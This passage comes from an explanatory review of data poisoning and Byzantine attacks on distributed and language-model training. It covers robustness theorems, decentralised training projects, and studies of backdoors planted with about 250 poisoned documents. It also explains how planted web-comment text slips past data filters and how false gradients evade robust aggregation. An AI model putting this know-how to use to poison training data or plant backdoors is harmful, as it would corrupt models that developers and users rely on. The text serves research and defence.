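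(f/n) · (ζ²/μ)

Here ζ² is the average squared deviation of honest gradients from their mean, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. They then showed that momentum combined with the trimmed mean achieves an error of the same order even against Byzantine participants, who are the stronger attackers.

The theorem allows non-convex losses but requires every point where the loss is flat to be a global minimum, a condition neural networks do not generally satisfy. It also assumes that one value of ζ holds for all parameters, the kind of assumption Allouah and colleagues had criticised. Under these conditions, the error does not depend on ζ if every participant has a few corrupted data points, but it grows with ζ² if the same amount of poison is concentrated in a few fully corrupted participants. Concentrated poison is therefore the greater threat when honest participants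 differ a lot.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found a case in which false gradients are provably worse. They studied generalisation, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Their proof uses stability, meaning how much the model's loss on any data point can change if one honest training example changes. With a rule that averages the n − f most consistent gradients, and with convex losses, dishonest participants add instability of the following order:

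under data poisoning: f / (n − f)

under Byzantine behaviour: √( f / (n − 2f) ), proved for f ≥ n/3

For 15 participants, 7 of them dishonest, these expressions are 0.88 and 2.65. In the construction behind the second, half of the honest participants pull the model one way and half the other. The Byzantine participants send values that make the rule discard one half, and they switch to a different value when a single honest example changes. Participants who only poison data have to choose that data before training begins, and the loss function limits the gradients it can produce. In a simulation of this artificial case with 15 participants, Byzantine behaviour caused the larger error for every f from 1 to 7. When less than one third of participants are dishonest, it is unproven whether the gap is more than a constant factor.

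These findings do not contradict the 2022 theorem. In that theorem, the honest participants' data is fixed, and the poisoned dataset is chosen to lead the global model to a given target. Boudou and colleagues change one honest example and keep the poisoned dataset the same. A poisoned dataset that works before the change may not work after it, whereas a Byzantine participant can adapt to both cases. The 2026 bound of Farhadkhani and colleagues concerns how well training minimises the honest participants' loss when they draw fresh data at every step, so it does not cover overfitting to a fixed dataset.

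Boudou and colleagues also object that the 2022 paper considers only ordinary, non-robust training, and the server in that paper does simply add up the gradients. But the plain-distance penalty limits each gradient's length to λ, so the theorem also covers a system that one attacker cannot control at will. Still, "equivalence" is too broad a word. In a convex system, poisoned data can force the same final model as any converging gradient attack, but an attacker who can react during training has further options.

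Participants could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, to show that their updates come from data they committed to in advance, without revealing the data. A Byzantine participant could then attack only by poisoning its data. The server would still need a robust aggregation rule, because the committed data may be false.

### Training on strangers' computers

False gradients have become a direct concern in training language models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with suitable hardware could help train over the internet. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text.

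The cost argument of Shejwalkar and colleagues does not apply to such projects. Participants own their machines, so one who wants to attack does not have to break into any. Each participant is expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, so there will hardly be millions of honest participants to dilute a false update. Poisoning the data is a less obvious attack than sending false gradients, because the organisers supply the training text.

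Each participant trains for 30 steps and then sends a compressed version of the total change to its model. A validator tests some updates by checking whether they lower the loss on small batches of text. If an update helps more on random text than on the text assigned to its sender, the sender gets a negative score, which discourages copying. The system then rescales the selected updates relative to their median length and averages them. Rescaling limits the length of a false update but not its direction. A harmful change that appears only on rare inputs would also hardly affect the loss on a small batch. The theorems on Byzantine participants take their number, f, as given, whereas anyone may join this system.

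*Agora* (2026) presents a system for consumer graphics cards whose owners may join or leave without warning. It splits the model among the participants, so none of them holds all the parameters. The theorems discussed here do not directly apply to this system, because they assume that each participant sends a vector for the whole model.

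## Whether large models can be secured, and what follows for AI safety

Most companies that build large models control the computers they train on, so outsiders cannot send them false gradients. The training data is easier for outsiders to reach, because much of it comes from the public. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022, revised 2023), El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, including Hoang and Guerraoui, argue that this access is enough to prevent a large model from being both highly accurate and secure.

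Their argument begins with how much text training requires. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all books together have perhaps 10 trillion. In a decade, a billion people who each type 300 words a day produce a hundred times as many words as all those books. Developers therefore turn to what people write online. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. Recommendation algorithms can only be trained on user data, because they learn from what users watch and share.

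Anyone who can influence such a system reaches a huge audience, which gives governments and companies a reason to corrupt its data. The researchers think far more money goes into disinformation than into reliable public information, so a model trained on web text may learn more from propaganda than from good sources.

Training averages the gradients computed from all this data, so anyone who can shift the average can change the model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that the average can be protected if most users are honest, agree with each other and supply plenty of data. But people complete a phrase such as "vaccines are" in very different ways. Each person also supplies far fewer data points than the model has parameters, so their gradients would differ by chance even if they agreed. Both kinds of difference make an attacker's gradients harder to tell apart from honest ones.

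### Alignment and the proposed remedies

Hoang had already connected data poisoning with alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match what people want. *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2018) divides the task among five algorithms: Erin collects data, Dave infers the state of the world from it, Charlie estimates how desirable people would find that state, Bob turns the estimate into rewards, and Alice acts to earn them. As Alice's influence grows, others have more to gain by feeding Erin false data.

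Hoang writes that a system's robustness is "often limited by its weakest component", so all five components need protection. The roadmap proposes running many copies of each and combining their outputs with Byzantine-resilient rules, so that a single hacked copy of Bob could not set Alice's reward. It suggests combining the views of people who disagree through majority judgment, a voting method that usually takes the median of everyone's scores.

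El-Mhamdi and colleagues return to this point in their 2022 paper, writing that alignment may most lack "a large-scale secure database of reliable human judgments". If attackers can corrupt those judgments, an AI that follows the judgments perfectly will serve the attackers. This is the main reason to treat robustness as a precondition for safe AI. The argument is strongest for systems that learn from millions of unvetted people. It is weaker when a company pays a few hundred people to rate its model's answers, because the company has far fewer contributors to check.

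The researchers have little faith in the usual fixes, which are testing, further training on cleaner data, and hidden instructions to the model. About 15% of each day's Google searches are new, for example, so no test can cover everything that users will ask. They propose four other measures:

- Certify the people and organisations that supply data, ideally with a proof of personhood, a unique digital identity for every human being.
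- Build secure public databases of human judgments. They cite Tournesol, the nonprofit that Hoang co-founded, as one project of this kind.
- Presume non-compliance. As with aircraft and medicines, developers would have to show that a large model is lawful before they could sell it.
- Stop the large-scale deployment and sale of large models until they are secure.

All the theorems rely on the assumption that f is known and small, which certification would address. The limits on robust averaging also apply to a database of judgments, because it too comes from users, but a score for one item is much easier to protect than a trillion parameters. The impossibility result alone is not enough to support the moratorium, because unavoidable error is a reason to stop only if it is large enough to do harm.

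### One malicious user in a thousand

The paper tries to show how large the error is with an example. By a version of the f/h bound, if all honest vectors lie within a distance Δ of zero, no algorithm can guarantee a squared error below

(f/h)² · Δ²

The researchers assume that Δ grows with the square root of the number of parameters, as it does if each coordinate has a typical size of about 1. For a model with 10¹² parameters, Δ² is then 10¹². With one malicious user in a thousand, this gives

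squared error ≥ (1/1,000)² · 10¹² = 10⁶

The figure of a million is a squared distance, and the corresponding squared radius is 10¹². The error itself is 1,000 and the radius is 1,000,000, so the attacker shifts the average by a thousandth of the radius. The typical error in each coordinate is 0.001, where honest values are around 1. A model with a hundred parameters would have the same error per coordinate, so the example does not show that large models are harder to secure. The example also describes a worst case, in which some honest users may hold the exact opposite of everyone else's view.

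An error of a thousandth could still be serious if honest vectors mostly cancel out. Suppose only a millionth of each vector's length points in a direction that improves the model. In the example, that useful part has a length of 1, and an error of 1,000 would be a thousand times as large. Hoang's 2024 paper, *The poison of dimensionality*, is about this situation.

### Why more parameters can help an attacker

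Hoang considers a model with D parameters, trained on H honest and P poisoned data points. Every data point contributes its own gradient. The training algorithm combines them with the geometric median or with the clipped mean, which shortens any gradient above a set length before averaging. The theorem states that linear and logistic regression are open to arbitrary model manipulation if

D ≥ 169 · H² / P²

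For any target model, an attacker can therefore choose P data points that make the combined gradient zero at that model, so training stops there.

The geometry of high dimensions explains this. Two random directions on a sheet of paper often point roughly the same way or roughly opposite ways. In D dimensions, the part of a random vector that lies along any given direction is typically only about 1/√D of its length, or 1/1,300 for a model with 1.69 million parameters. Honest gradients are therefore almost at right angles to one another and to the direction that would improve the model.

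Every gradient pulls on the geometric median with a force of 1. The attacker supplies data that the target model fits perfectly, so at the target, the poisoned gradients are all zero. Together they can hold the geometric median at zero against a force of up to P. The honest gradients would pull with a force of H if they all pointed the same way, but because they mostly cancel out, their combined force is very likely no more than 13H/√D. The attacker therefore wins if

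P ≥ 13H / √D

Squaring and rearranging this gives the condition in the theorem. With one poisoned point per hundred honest ones, the threshold is 169 · 100², or about 1.7 million parameters. For linear regression, the attacker can simply draw inputs from the same distribution as the honest ones and label them as the target model would, so the inputs alone do not reveal the poisoning.

The theorem also assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, which is not true of real images and texts. The model must have at least 1,024 parameters, and H must be at least 6,272 · D · ln D, which is around 150 billion honest data points for 1.7 million parameters. Hoang also gives a version for smaller datasets, but with 1% poison and a model of this size, it still requires about 76 billion.

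This is consistent with the 2021 guarantee, which is strong only if honest participants can draw enough data to make their gradients precise. Here each data point acts as a separate participant and its gradient stays imprecise, so honest gradients differ widely and the guarantee allows a large error. The theorem also does not cover the trimmed mean, which one of the 2021 procedures uses. It proves only that training would stay at the attacker's model if it got there, which leaves open whether it ever would.

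Grouping the data by source should help, because a gradient from a thousand honest points is more informative than one from a single point. Hoang conjectures that the safe model size grows in proportion to the amount of data per source. If so, certifying sources would allow larger models as well as keep out fake accounts.

Hoang's experiments tested whether the problem extends beyond the rules in the theorem, using the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median. On artificial data, two poisoned gradients out of 5,002 were enough to badly damage linear regression with the trimmed mean, and less than 1% poison was enough to damage logistic regression with the median. As the model grew, its error fell and then rose, eventually exceeding that of an untrained model. The best model was smaller when there was more poison. The same U-shaped curve appeared with at most 1% poison on MNIST and on FashionMNIST,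 a similar set of clothing images.

The attacker in these tests is stronger than the one in the theorem. On the artificial data, the attacker knows the correct model and sends a new false gradient at every step, pointing away from that model. A poisoned dataset chosen in advance cannot reproduce this attack.

For neural networks, Hoang offers only an informal argument that the threshold grows with the number of possible labels, and expects it to be higher still in practice. Even so, the paper advises that models for language processing and recommendation should not exceed billions of parameters.

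### Poisoning tests on language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, have since tested poisoning on language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving each about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they report that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were too few. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

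In one respect, this result is worse than Hoang's formula suggests. If the data grows in step with the model, the formula implies that the amount of poison an attacker needs grows in proportion to √D. The largest model was about 22 times the size of the smallest, so the attacker should have needed nearly five times as many documents, but the number hardly changed. But this attacker gained only one narrow behaviour, whereas Hoang's can choose the whole model. The tests also used ordinary training, so they do not show how well a robust aggregation rule would have worked.

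Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Two studies from 2026 tested this and got opposite results. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one brand over another. This raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the promoted brand by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after post-training. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept 7.4 of 18.6 points. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors survived clean post-training and worked more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

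The difference may come from what the attackers planted. Post-training changes how a model answers questions in general, which could remove a mild preference, but clean data is unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. The two teams also used different post-training data, so this is only a guess.

Other results do not show a simple trend with size either. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested models from 2 to 32 billion parameters with poisoned fine-tuning data, and found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the loss of general quality instead of a planted behaviour. They fitted it with

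loss of quality ≈ C · (poisoned share)^a

Both C and a rose with model size. Poisoning therefore damages larger models more when the poisoned share is high, but may damage them less when it is very low.

### Curated data and central control

Developers do not have to train on everything the public supplies. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that training only on high-quality data would greatly reduce performance, and that many books, too, contain prejudice or outdated medical advice. But their impossibility proof assumes that the algorithm receives only vectors and has no other way to tell honest users from liars. Real developers also know which website a text came from, and can inspect the data once the attacker can no longer change it.

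Graf and colleagues estimated how much protection this provides in practice by simulating text planted in the comment sections of web pages and running the pages through a public data-cleaning pipeline. Only 5.5% of the affected pages passed the filters. After accounting for how many pages have comments, they estimated that about 0.13% of all crawled pages could carry planted text into the training data. That is still about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large public dataset. At this rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which is feasible with automated posting. The filters score whole pages for quality and are not designed to detect attacks. The researchers suggest treating comments separately from the main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously.

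Central control removes the threat of false gradients but requires everyone to trust the company. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever runs the central server can plant a backdoor that nobody else can feasibly detect. They conclude that training should be decentralised and open to verification. But decentralised training lets participants send false gradients, and the guarantees against those are weak when honest participants differ. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether the company or the participants are more likely to cheat.

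### Honest data and minority views

El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that even a perfect defence against liars would not make a model safe. Real people also write hate speech and spread false claims, and a model that reproduces the average of what they write will repeat both. It will also neglect what the researchers call mute news, important subjects that get little attention, such as some human rights abuses. Other dangers do not come from the training data. In Hoang's roadmap, for example, Alice might tamper with the other algorithms to increase her own reward. Robust aggregation can limit the harm from a few corrupted copies of Bob, but it would not help if Alice had corrupted most of them.

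Guerraoui is more hopeful in EPFL's article *Trustworthy AI without trusted data*. He and his team believe that it is possible to build trustworthy AI without trusting any individual source of data. The article is about ByzFL, a software library that EPFL developed with the French research institute Inria. ByzFL simulates attacks on federated learning and provides robust aggregation rules to resist them. In the article's example, three sensors report temperatures of 6, 7 and 9 degrees and a fourth reports −20, which barely affects the median.

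Guerraoui's optimism is compatible with the 2022 paper, which he co-wrote. He believes that most data is good, and robust rules work well if honest sources also largely agree, as thermometers in the same room do. He doesn't consider today's AI ready for hospitals, cars or aeroplanes, and he would like Switzerland to certify safe systems, which is close to the paper's call for certification before sale. Users of ByzFL can show that a model resists the attacks they simulate, but an attacker may find another.

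The temperature example also shows a possible drawback of robustness. If the fourth sensor is in a freezer, −20 is correct, and the median discards a true reading. People with unusual views or needs face the same problem, because a rule that uses only their numbers cannot distinguish them from a group of liars. Majority judgment has a similar effect, since someone who would be ruined by a decision moves the median no further than someone who mildly dislikes it. Few people mention mute news, by definition, so a filter against outliers could make it even less visible.

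Weaker filters would not necessarily serve minorities better. Graf and colleagues point out that less text exists online in smaller languages, so an attacker can more easily flood them with poisoned text. Personalised learning is a partial solution, because active users also get their own local model. It helps least when one decision applies to everyone, such as which posts a platform removes.
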